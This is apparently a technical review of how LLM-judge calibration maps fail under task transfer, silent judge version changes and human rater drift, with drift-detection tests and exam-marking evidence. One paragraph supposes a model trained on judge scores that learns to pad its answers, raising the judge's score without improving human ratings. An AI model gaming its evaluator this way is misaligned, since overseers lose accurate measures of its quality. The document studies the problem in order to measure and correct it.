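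Carried-over calibration did more harm to stronger judges. For the four additional open-weight judges, whose raw Brier score was 0.299, a carried-over Platt map did harm in 55% of transfers and made the score slightly worse on average. A Platt map fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved the score by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, the carried-over map worsened the score by 0.052, while the map fitted on new labels improved it by the same amount and did no harm in the 56 transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one judge, but the pattern suggests that the 34% may be too low for the judges teams use now.

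A carried-over map can also disrupt decisions. When a rule accepted every answer with a probability of at least 50%, a Platt map fitted on the other tasks reduced the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%. The map hardly changed the order of the answers, but it lowered many of their probabilities below 50%.

### Why weighting did not help

Reweighting the old labels to resemble the new task made no difference to these transfers. To find out whether the problem lay in the weights or the assumptions, Afrin and Shihab created artificial shifts from the real judge records, so that they knew what had changed. The figures are average Brier scores, and the last column uses the true weights, which a team would not have.

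| Shift | Platt map | With estimated correction | With true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, mild | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Covariate shift, designed to mislead the map | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| Real change of task | 0.362 | 0.362 | – |

The second row shows that weighting works under the conditions it is designed for. The experimenters chose a relation between score and correctness that a Platt map cannot fit, and placed the source and target items at opposite ends of the score range. Estimated weights then recovered all the available improvement. Under mild covariate shift, the map was already adequate, and under conditional shift, no weighting could help.

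In the real transfers, the old and new tasks had so little in common that a classifier could tell their questions apart nearly perfectly, as expected for mathematics problems and dialogue summaries. Every old item looked equally unlike the new task, so all the old items received nearly the same weight, and weighting them changed nothing. Weighting failed because support coverage was lacking, at least in the word-based description of the questions that the classifier used. Conditional shift may also have been present, but this experiment cannot show it.

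Teams often look for problems by checking the effective sample size, which falls when a few anchors carry most of the weight. Here it stayed high, at 23.9 out of 24, which looks almost perfect. Landesberg and Narayan had the same problem when they reweighted logged answers from an old system to evaluate new ones. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size for the new systems from below 1% to above 80% of the total, but the method still ordered only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

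A correction for label shift, which uses the new task's unlabelled scores to estimate its pass rate, worsened the average Brier score by 0.023 compared with the raw judge and did harm in 49% of transfers. Evidently, the tasks differ in more than their share of correct answers.

### Cheaper warning signs

The difference in pass rate between the old and new tasks, a simpler statistic that a team might use to decide whether to recalibrate, predicted little of the harm from a Platt map. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 for answers from the second model. Using the same labels to measure both the difference and the harm would have given an inflated correlation of 0.44.

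Afrin and Shihab also derived a statistical test that can prove a transferred map is badly calibrated. The test makes almost no assumptions, so it needs many labels. In their simulations, it never detected a bad map with 256 labels from each task, and it detected 13% of bad maps with 1,024. The residual check needs far fewer labels because it uses the residuals' actual spread instead of allowing for the worst possible spread.

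Only the judge's raw error on 16 labelled items from the new task predicted trouble with both answer-writing models. But a team with those 16 labels can use them to fit a temperature map, and the experiments suggest it should.

### Systems that learn from the judge

Teams often use the same judge to improve a system and to measure the result. To improve the system, they may keep the highest-scoring of several answers or train the model to score higher, and these two practices affect the judge's calibration differently.

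Suppose judge scores and human ratings both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, with a correlation of 0.7. The system writes 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The kept answers have an average judge score of 1.77. If the average human rating at each judge score is the same for all prompts, selecting by judge score doesn't change it, so a calibration map correctly estimates an average human rating of 0.7 × 1.77 = 1.24. Prediction-powered inference instead adds the anchors' average gap between human rating and judge score to 1.77. For anchors drawn from ordinary answers that gap is zero, so the estimate is 1.77, which is 0.53 too high. The map, however, has few anchors to fit at high scores, since only about 4 in 100 ordinary anchors score 1.77 or more.

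Training can make the map itself wrong. If a model learns to pad its answers in a way that adds 0.5 to the judge's score and nothing to the human rating, people's average rating at each score falls. The map then overestimates the human ratings of the new answers by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is a conditional shift, and the old anchors contain no sign of it unless some of them have the same padding.

*Range-GRPO* (2026) describes a method for training models on intervals of judge scores instead of single scores. Because each training update can move the model's answers away from those used for calibration, the method uses RoWCI to reweight the anchors as training proceeds. The paper contrasts this with an earlier training method that uses calibrated intervals without explicitly correcting for the shift. Weighting can correct for padding if the features include length and the anchors include some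 padded answers, but it can't correct for a trick that first appears during training.

The size of this effect on a calibration remains poorly measured. Badshah, Landesberg, Fiedler, Afrin and their co-authors all tested systems that nobody had trained or selected on the judge's scores. The nearest evidence is that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code, but the cause there was the judge's preference for its own output, not training. Researchers could measure the effect by fitting the map before training starts and having people rate a random sample of about 173 answers after it ends, which would take little work compared with training a model.

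### Agreement between the studies, and where their labels come from

The experiments agree most clearly that labels from the new setting help. Sixteen were enough to improve a map in Afrin and Shihab's transfers, and dividing the anchors between two models prevented most of the damage in Fiedler's comparisons. In the *CS-WCP* experiments, a simpler method that treats the estimated group shares as exact left 59 natural transfers below 90%. Tuning it on 60 labels from the new task cut that number to 11, although the average size of its sets grew from 1.84 to 1.92 of the two possible verdicts. The two papers by Afrin and Shihab use the same eight small judges and largely the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent.

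Few of the labels came from people.

| Study | What changed | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Badshah and colleagues | Benchmark | Human preferences |
| Shihab and Afrin | Mix of answers; task | Answer keys, fixed rules, unit tests |
| Landesberg and Narayan | Graded system | GPT-5 scores in the main experiment |
| Fiedler | Graded model | Answer key |
| Afrin and Shihab | Task; answer-writing model | Answer keys, fixed rules, unit tests, a small model for borderline cases |

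Only Badshah and colleagues relied on human judgments throughout. Landesberg and Narayan's smaller experiment on Chatbot Arena pairs appears to use visitors' votes, but their main result depends on GPT-5. If GPT-5 has some of the same biases as the cheaper judge, such as favoring long answers, the residuals will look closer to zero than they would with human raters. Answer keys avoid that problem but measure only correctness, while people rating a customer-service reply also care about tone, effort and length.

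None of these five studies calibrated judge scores to human ratings on a 1–5 scale for one task and then applied that calibration to another. A company does this when it calibrates on refund questions and then grades replies about late parcels.

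## Replayed and recorded changes in the judge

The transfer experiments kept the judge fixed and changed what it graded. In practice the judge also changes, often under the same name, so a team can keep applying a calibration map that it fitted to a different model.

### How a judge changes under the same name

A judge consists of a model, a scoring prompt and some settings, and a change to any of them can move its scores. Teams edit the prompt themselves, so they know when it changed. The model is harder to track because most teams request it by name from a provider's servers, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of the same service.

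Google offers aliases such as gemini-flash-latest, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. According to its change log, Google switched that alias in January 2026 and again in May, so a team that used the alias as its judge got a different judge each time.

A more specific model name doesn't guarantee that the model behind it stays the same. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) announced that the version dated 03-25 "now points to" the version dated 05-06, so developers would get the new model without doing anything. In March 2026 Google redirected gemini-3-pro-preview to gemini-3.1-pro-preview in the same way. For production use, Google recommends "stable" names, which "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as an example. It released that model in May 2026 and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash on October 8.

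A redirect is better than an outage for a chatbot but worse for a calibrated judge, because a failed call alerts the team, while a redirected call returns a plausible score from a different judge. A reply under Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* had told developers that calls to the old name would return an error. A redirect can still be visible in the response. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer who had requested the 03-25 model noticed that the response listed 05-06 as its model version. A team can record that field with every score and stop when it changes, though this only catches changes that the provider reports there.

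Settings change as well. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and two related parameters, which control how random a model's output is. A team that relied on a low temperature to make its judge's scores repeatable may lose that option.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes the effects of small changes of this kind. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding tool, then reversed this a month later after users complained. In April it added a line to the tool's system prompt limiting the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. None of this affected models that developers called directly, so it is only an analogy for a change in a judge.

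A team can avoid silent changes to its judge by running an open-weight model on its own computers and keeping the same weights. But it will probably want a better judge eventually, and will then need to know how the replacement changes the scores.

### What a new version does to the scores

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. The proposals came from conference submissions, so human reviewers had already assessed them. Of the 348 proposals, 48 served as anchors, including 12 chosen for being sound and 12 for being flawed. The table gives the average change in score, in standard deviations.

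| Change of judge | On the anchors | On other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | 0.42 more lenient | – |

These are large shifts for a calibrated judge. If the customer-service company's judge has a standard deviation of 1.0 and a calibration slope of 0.86, a new version that is 0.3 standard deviations more lenient makes the old map's average 0.26 points too high. The 95% interval from 100 anchors was about ±0.10. The company also could not have guessed the direction of the shift, because newer versions were stricter in some families and more lenient in others.

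The average change in scores can also hide large changes in opposite directions. When Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by the reviewers' overall scores, Gemma 4 scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 had, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher. These changes largely cancel in the average. Gemma 4 was also the better judge, because the gap between its scores for sound and flawed anchors was almost four times as large as Gemma 3's. The old calibration map would still be wrong for it. A map fitted to a judge whose scores are too close together has to stretch them, so it exaggerates the differences if the new judge already spreads its scores out.

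Version 3.2 of Mistral's judge gave 93% of the non-anchor proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in version 3.2's scores but made no difference to version 3.1. Version 3.2 did not have this problem on a set of code reviews. A prompt that worked with one version may therefore not work with the next, and a test on one task is weak evidence about another.

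These judges give somewhat different scores each time they run, so the list of the top 30% of proposals changes even when the same version scores everything twice. Changing the version added 12 percentage points to that turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Without the repeat runs, all of the turnover could have been mistaken for an effect of the new version.

Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 judge calls before a team adopts a new version of a judge. If more than half of the new version's scores fall on one value, or it barely separates good anchors from bad, the team should not use it. If it reorders the items more than a repeat run of the same version would, the team should rescore its old items or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, the team can recalibrate. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing most of their data,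 but then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs.

Converting old scores to the new judge's scale is much less promising. A line fitted on 24 anchors failed to predict the average shift for either Qwen or Gemma. Even a line fitted on all 220 proposals in the larger pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. This is a problem for a team that wants to keep a long-running chart of individual scores, but it doesn't rule out refitting the map on the anchors, which doesn't use the old judge's scores.

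The anchors have to represent deployment, and here they did not. They overstated Gemma's average shift and understated GPT-5.5's. The units may explain part of the discrepancy, because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own set. But the two GPT versions also gave scores on opposite sides of the pass threshold for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the other proposals. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced this disagreement on the other proposals to 19%.

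### A test on frozen anchors

If a judge changes without the team deciding to change it, the team first has to notice the change and distinguish it from a change in the chatbot. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to do both.

People rate a fixed set of anchors once, before monitoring starts. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly drawn anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth deployment item. The test tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human rating, and compares it with the original judge's average gap on the same anchors. The anchors are old answers that never change, so only a change in the judge can affect this gap, even if the chatbot gets worse.

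The team could detect a change in the judge's average score on the anchors without the human ratings. Those ratings are the same before and after, so the change in the average gap is exactly the change in the judge's average score. Comparing each new score with the original judge's score on the same anchor would reveal the same change, and would do so sooner if the two versions agree with each other more closely than they agree with people. The team needs the human ratings after the alarm, when it has to refit the map.

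### Why the test can be inspected at any time

A common way to monitor a judge is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent gaps each time a new one arrives. A single test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, but testing after every new score creates hundreds of chances for one. When Li simulated this rolling z-test on streams in which nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of them in one dataset and 67% in the other.

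Li's own test is based on betting:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1. Before the judge re-scores each anchor, bet that its gap will be lower than the baseline. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results.
2. Rescale the gap to lie between 0 and 1, and multiply the stake by 1 + λ × (baseline − gap). A cap on λ keeps the stake from going below zero.
3. If the judge has not changed, the gap equals the baseline on average. The bet is then fair, and no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average.
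4. In a fair game that starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. If more than 1% of players could reach 100 and stop there, the average stake would be above 1. This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939.
5. Run a second bet that the gap will be higher than the baseline, and repeat both for every rubric. With five rubrics there are ten bets. If the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

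The word "ever" in step 4 means that the 10% covers all the checks together, however many there are, so the team can check after every anchor and stop whenever it likes.

If the judge becomes harsher, the bets become favourable and the stake grows exponentially. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge starts scoring 0.2 lower. The rescaled gap falls by 0.1, so with λ = 1 the stake grows by about 10% per anchor. It passes 100 after roughly 48 anchors, or about 240 items at one anchor for every five items.

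### "System" or "judge"

Li runs this test alongside a second one that looks for declines in the chatbot's quality. A cheap judge scores every item, the strong judge scores a sample, and an alarm goes off when the strong judge's average for some topic and rubric has fallen too far. If the strong judge becomes harsher, this alarm can go off even if the chatbot hasn't gotten worse.

When the quality alarm goes off, the rule therefore waits for a further number of items, called the guard window, to see whether the anchor alarm follows. The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm has already gone off or does so within the window, and "system" otherwise. When both the chatbot and the judge have changed, the rule still returns "judge", because a team can't trust a fall in quality measured by a judge that has changed. The team has to recalibrate the judge before checking quality again.

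A wrong verdict of "system" occurs when the quality alarm fires before the anchor alarm by more than the guard window. The team can make this less likely by re-scoring anchors more often or by lengthening the window. A longer window only delays the verdict when the chatbot is at fault. It doesn't raise the chance of blaming an unchanged judge, because the 10% limit on that chance holds for any length of time.

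### What the replays found

Li tested the rule on two collections, each with about 1,500 items that humans had already rated. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot answers rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. The simulated streams were 1,200 items long, and the judge changed after item 300. Li used the same settings for both collections.

The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it. In the other, the same model received a stricter prompt, which told it to "reserve 4 for flawless work" and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. The table shows the results with 200 anchors, one re-scored for every five items. For the stricter prompt, the guard window was 300 items, the widest Li tried, and half of the 120 runs also included a real fall in the chatbot's quality.

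| Change | Dataset | Shift by rubric, on a 0–1 scale | Verdict of "judge" | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | HelpSteer2 | −0.01 to +0.07 | 60 of 60 | 498 |
| New version | TL;DR | +0.03 to +0.07 | 50 of 60 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | −0.15 to +0.03 | 110 of 120 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | −0.23 to −0.10 | 120 of 120 | 205 |

The new version's shift of 0.07 is about 0.28 points on a 1–5 scale, which is large enough to be worth catching. The test needed around 100 re-scored anchors to detect it. Two of the 60 successes on HelpSteer2 were probably luck, because Li reports a detection rate of 97%, or 58 of 60, in a separate comparison of detectors that evidently doesn't count alarms before the change.

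No run blamed the chatbot for the new version's scores, but this was not much of a test. The new version was more lenient, and the quality alarm responds only to falls. Li makes this point too, and treats the stricter prompt as the real test of the rule. There, the guard window made a clear difference on HelpSteer2, where the number of correct verdicts rose from 91 of 120 with a window of 50 items to 102 with 150 and 110 with 300. On TL;DR the stricter prompt lowered the scores further, so the anchor alarm came sooner, and even the shortest window gave 115 correct verdicts. (Li's abstract has 240 of 240 for TL;DR, but the results add up to 120.)

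In the ten TL;DR runs that missed the new version, the verdict was "none". Li describes such misses as failing safe, because nobody blames the chatbot by mistake. But they are not safe for a team that reports calibrated scores, because the team keeps using the old map with a more lenient judge, which makes the chatbot look better than it is.

When the rolling z-test worked, it caught the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 after a median of 138 items, compared with 370 for the betting test. But in 16 of 60 runs it raised an alarm before anything changed. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, with a threshold set on 60 unchanged streams. Its false alarm rate was 8% on HelpSteer2 and 3% on TL;DR, but it detected the new version in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The betting test raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams in each dataset.

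### Too few anchors, or too few re-scores

The rule is often wrong when the anchor test is slow. Li repeated the experiment with 50 anchors, re-scoring one for every 20 items and using a guard window of 50. An artificial change lowered every score from the judge by about 0.25. When only the judge had changed, the rule attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. When the chatbot had also become worse, the rule returned "system" in 50 and 54 of 60 runs. That verdict is correct about the chatbot, but the team would keep relying on a changed judge. With 200 anchors re-scored four times as often, the errors when only the judge had changed fell to 0 and 5 of 60.

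Li attributes the failure to an anchor budget that was too small, but the experiment changed both the size of the anchor set and how often the judge re-scored an anchor. The delays suggest that the frequency of re-scoring mattered more. On HelpSteer2, the median delay was 420 items when the judge re-scored one anchor per 20 items, and 120 items when it re-scored one per five. The test needed about the same number of re-scores in both cases (21 and 24), but they took longer to accumulate at the lower rate. The size of the set has little effect on the test's speed, because the judge re-scores one anchor at a time however many there are. A larger set mainly makes the anchors more representative.

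This helps a team with only 50 or 100 anchors, because re-scoring needs no new human ratings. If the judge already scores every deployment item, re-scoring one anchor for every five items increases judge calls by 20%.

Such a team could also re-score all its anchors at once whenever it suspects a change, and compare the new scores with the old ones item by item. On HelpSteer2's helpfulness rubric, the new version of the judge gave the same score as the old one on 64% of items and scored 0.064 higher on average. If the other scores mostly moved by one step of 0.25, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 50 anchors, the standard error is 0.14/√50 ≈ 0.02, so the shift of 0.064 is more than three standard errors. In Li's test, re-scoring 50 anchors at a rate of one per 20 items detected the same change in 4 of 60 runs. A team that repeats the full comparison every week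 would still need to adjust for the higher chance of a false alarm across repeated tests.

### How far the results carry

Li collected each judge's scores once and replayed them in different random orders to produce the 60 runs in each row of the table. The evidence therefore covers only one change of model and one change of prompt, each on two datasets. The change of model, which Li calls a "silent version bump", was also a switch to a smaller model from a different product line. Google's own redirects have mostly been from one version to the next within a line.

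Replaying stored scores also makes an unchanged judge perfectly repeatable, but Zhang and Yang's repeat runs show that real judges are not. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the team knows the original judge's average gap exactly. If the score for the same anchor typically varies by 0.1 from call to call, a baseline from a single pass over 200 anchors is off by about 0.1/√200 = 0.007. That error is too small to matter in a stream of 1,200 items, but a test that runs for months could eventually detect it and raise a false alarm. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce the error.

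A change that affects only some items is harder to detect. The test averages over all topics, so if a judge starts scoring programming questions 0.3 lower and they make up a tenth of the anchors, the average moves by only 0.03. A change like Gemma's, with lower scores for weak items and higher scores for strong ones, could leave the average gap almost unchanged. Tracking the gap separately for low-rated and high-rated anchors would reveal it, but each group would have fewer anchors.

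The test also takes the frozen human ratings as the standard. If people would now rate the anchors differently, the test cannot show it.

### An alarm on the slope

Morandi suggests monitoring the slope b of the calibration line and raising an alarm when there is more than a 5% chance that it is below 0.3. The method can calculate this chance because it is Bayesian and gives a probability for each possible slope. Morandi argues that when the alarm is raised, the judge's scores carry so little information about human ratings that the team should fix the prompt and stop correcting the scores.

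That is reasonable advice about a useless judge, but the alarm is a poor detector of change. The slope fitted to the original pairs of judge scores and human ratings never changes, so the alarm can respond only to new pairs. Morandi does not say where new pairs would come from. Re-scoring the old anchors would supply pairs that reflect a change in the judge, but to detect any other change the team has to pay for fresh human ratings.

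Even with new pairs, the alarm misses a uniform shift, which moves only the offset. For a judge that scores every item half a point lower (j′ = j − 0.5), Morandi's fitted line becomes

y = 1.10 + 0.86·j = 1.10 + 0.86·(j′ + 0.5) = 1.53 + 0.86·j′

A team that keeps using the old calibration line underestimates every rating by 0.43 points, and the alarm does not go off. Qwen's new version changed mostly in this way.

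The threshold is also very low. The fitted slopes in Morandi's simulation were 0.84 and 0.86. With 100 pairs and the same spread of scores, the slope would have to fall to about 0.44 to trigger the alarm. By then, the correlation between judge and human ratings would have dropped from 0.9 to about 0.46.

It would probably do better with a collapse like Mistral's. When a judge gives nearly every item the same score, the data hardly determine the slope, so the range of possible slopes is wide and likely to include values below 0.3. But a team can spot that kind of collapse without human ratings, by counting how often each score occurs.

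A team could also monitor the offset, which Morandi's model already estimates, but the line's estimate at the judge's average score is a better quantity to track. The offset is the estimate for a judge score of zero, which lies outside the 1–5 scale. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 0.14 points for the offset and about 0.05 at the average score, so the same change is about three times as large relative to the standard error at the average score.

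### Which check reveals which cause

Fresh human ratings of deployment items, as in the residual check, can detect any problem that makes the map wrong on average, but they don't identify the cause. Re-scoring the frozen anchors with the current judge isolates changes in the judge, and having people rate them again isolates changes in the raters. If the residuals have moved but neither anchor check shows a change, deployment most likely now includes items on which the judge makes errors that it did not make on the anchors. The judge's scores on deployment items are the easiest to monitor but the hardest to interpret, because a change in the items can look identical to a change in the judge.

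| Check | Mix of items changes | Judge changes | Raters change | Conditional shift on new kinds of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores on deployment items | Yes, if the new mix gets different scores | Yes, but it can look like a change in the items | No | No |
| Re-scoring frozen anchors with the current judge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Having people re-rate frozen anchors | No | No | Yes | No |
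| Fresh human ratings of deployment items | Only if the map becomes wrong on average | Yes, without showing the cause | Yes, without showing the cause | Yes, without showing the cause |

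## Changes in the human raters

A calibration map can go out of date even if the judge and the chatbot stay the same. The raters may become stricter or more lenient, other people may replace them, or the company may change the rating instructions.

### What each change does to the map

Suppose the raters in the customer-service example become 0.3 points stricter on every answer. The calibration line y = 1.10 + 0.86·j still turns a judge's 3 into 3.68, but the raters would now give 3.38. Every corrected score is 0.3 too high by the new standard, and so is the estimated average of 3.7. The estimate's 95% interval of ±0.10 has almost no chance of containing the new average, 3.4. Refitting on new ratings would lower the offset to 0.80 and leave the slope unchanged.

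Pass/fail corrections have the same problem. If raters used to pass 500 of 1,000 answers and now fail 100 of those, the true pass rate drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The Rogan–Gladen correction still returns 0.50, because the judge's pass rate and the stored sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

New raters can shift the average rating even if no individual rater's standards change. If half the raters leave and their replacements are 0.6 points stricter, the average falls by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The map is wrong by the same amount as before, but the team has to ask the current pool to rate the anchors again, because the original raters' ratings would show no change.

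New instructions rarely change every rating equally. If the company tells raters to give rude replies no more than a 2, the map will score rude replies too high but remain accurate for polite ones. *Writing marks deny thousands a level 4*, an article in the education magazine Tes, describes a change to the mark scheme in England's school tests. Markers had awarded writing marks in blocks, which left clusters of children on the same score. The new scheme used a continuous scale, which spread them out. Fewer children then scored just below the level 4 threshold in writing, so fewer could make up the difference with a strong reading score. A new mark scheme can therefore change a pass rate even if the average mark hardly moves.

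### What exam marking shows

The longest record of rater severity comes from exams. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes drift within a scoring session from differences in how raters apply the criteria in separate sessions. Differences between sessions matter most to a company that collects its anchors in one week and uses the map for a year, but most of the exam studies cover a single marking period.

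Congdon and McQueen (2000) analysed seven days of marking of writing by 8,285 elementary-school pupils. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reports that there were 16 raters and that the same rater's severity differed significantly between days. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, report 10 raters, of whom nine became stricter and one more lenient. These 10 may be the raters among the 16 whose severity clearly changed.

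Other studies found less movement in a common direction. Baird and colleagues describe a study in which 78 raters marked English writing for several weeks and became slightly stricter on average. In another, 101 raters marked 28 check essays for an American literature exam. A small proportion drifted, some up and some down, and most departures appeared at a single check rather than as a trend. In *Rater effects on essay scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) found no overall drift in the marking of England's national curriculum tests, but large swings within individual markers.

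Changes in individual raters' severity mostly cancel out in a large pool, but not in a small one. If each rater's severity changes independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average of 16 raters typically moves by 0.3/√16 = 0.075 points, while the average of three moves by 0.17. Collecting more anchors from the same three people doesn't reduce this error, and the usual interval doesn't account for it.

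*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, measured how markers' severity changed on the 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds by comparing their scores on check scripts with marks from an expert panel. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers started out 0.4 of a mark stricter than the panel, and new markers 0.9 of a mark stricter. By the fifth check, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient and new markers half a mark more lenient, which brought both groups closer to the panel. On the longer task, changes were generally not significant.

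This suggests that when a company uses a new rating firm, anchors from the first few days may reflect an unusually strict period. But the check scripts were few and probably unrepresentative, and the markers knew they could lose the job for poor marking, so their everyday marking may have drifted more than the check scripts showed.

Evidence from longer periods gives more reason to doubt an old calibration. Baird and colleagues analysed geography and psychology exams from 2009 to 2011 and found no drift within a marking period. Between years, markers' relative severity correlated moderately in geography but not significantly in psychology. However, the markers differed little in severity, so a low correlation is partly to be expected.

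The closest evidence on how long a calibration map stays valid comes from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing exam. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) estimated each rater's strictness and tested how long the estimates remained useful for correcting scores. According to Park's summary, the corrections worked within one to two months but were ineffective or even counterproductive after five to six. These were corrections for individual raters, and a calibration to the average of a whole pool may well last longer.

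*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters were not stable from year to year, and past data became less useful for prediction as the group's membership changed. The group was less stable after a large intake of new raters than when it kept its members.

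The raters' backgrounds may matter less if they all apply a detailed mark scheme. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington had 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers and 181 undergraduates mark 199 partial exam scripts in English. Overall, the groups were equally accurate, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates.

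How much rater changes matter depends on how the scores are used, because even a small shift matters to people near a threshold. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable marking in mathematics and mixed changes in English. The cumulative effect on pupils was less than one point on scales that span 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company and so has an interest in the result, but a small effect is plausible because individual changes would tend to cancel out in a large programme. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, by Yen, Ochieng and colleagues, found that adjusting for rater changes in a statewide writing test altered which proficiency level pupils reached.

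### Trend scoring

If average marks fall, either the candidates or the raters may have changed. Trend scoring separates the two by having current raters re-mark a sample of old papers. Yen and colleagues, for example, had the first year's papers re-marked before comparing them with the second year's.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose raters gave its answers an average of 3.7 in January and 3.5 in December, which looks like a decline. The team mixes January's answers into the batch rated in December, and the December raters give them an average of 3.4. The raters have become 0.3 points stricter, and by their current standard the chatbot has improved from 3.4 to 3.5.

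The measured change in the raters depends on which old answers the team picks for re-marking. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) illustrates this with raters who now give a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, whatever the answer's old mark. Although the raters behave the same way in every case, the average stays the same if half the re-marked answers originally had a 2. If 90% had a 2, the raters appear 0.4 points stricter, and if 80% had a 1, they appear 0.3 points more lenient.

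Real raters are less random, but the same effect can still mislead a team. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one point and two people's ratings of the same answer correlate at 0.7. Answers whose old ratings averaged one point above the mean would then get new ratings about 0.3 points lower, even if standards had not changed, because some of the old ratings were high by chance. A team that re-rates its file of excellent answers would therefore see the same apparent drift as in the example above. Picking answers by the judge's score avoids this error, provided that score is unrelated to how generous the original rater happened to be.

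Donoghue and Sgammato ran a large simulation of these designs. The ordinary paired test controlled false alarms only when the re-marked papers had the same distribution of marks as the original ones. Their alternative groups the papers by original mark, compares each group's new marks with second marks that other raters gave to papers with the same original mark on the first occasion, and then combines the comparisons. This kept false alarms to about 2% on average however the papers were chosen, but it requires those earlier second marks. A team that may want to check for drift later should therefore have two people rate each anchor at the start.

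Detecting a shift of 0.3 takes few ratings. If the difference between old and new ratings of the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.7, the formula for the residual check gives (2.80 × 0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 43 answers. A shift of 0.1 takes about 384. Both numbers assume many different raters. If only two people do the re-rating, the measured shift may be specific to them.

The current raters should not see the old ratings. Baird and colleagues cite a study in which supervisors disagreed less with a marker when they could see the original mark. The old answers should also look like ordinary work, because context affects marks. Park describes an experiment in which essays got higher marks after a poor essay, even when raters had model essays to refer to. January's answers might therefore score higher in a separate batch than among December's better ones.

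Exam boards hide pre-marked answers in markers' normal work, a practice called seeding. In the exams that Baird and colleagues studied, the seeded answers were too few and not chosen randomly enough to support general conclusions about reliability.

### People who rate AI answers

People's judgments of the same AI output can change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to one of their own questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

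This instability limits how well any judge can appear to do. Ignoring ties, agreement would be 68% if each person had a settled preference and voted for it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a judge that always picked each person's settled preference would then match only 80% of single votes. Such random inconsistency widens the intervals around calibrated scores but doesn't bias an average.

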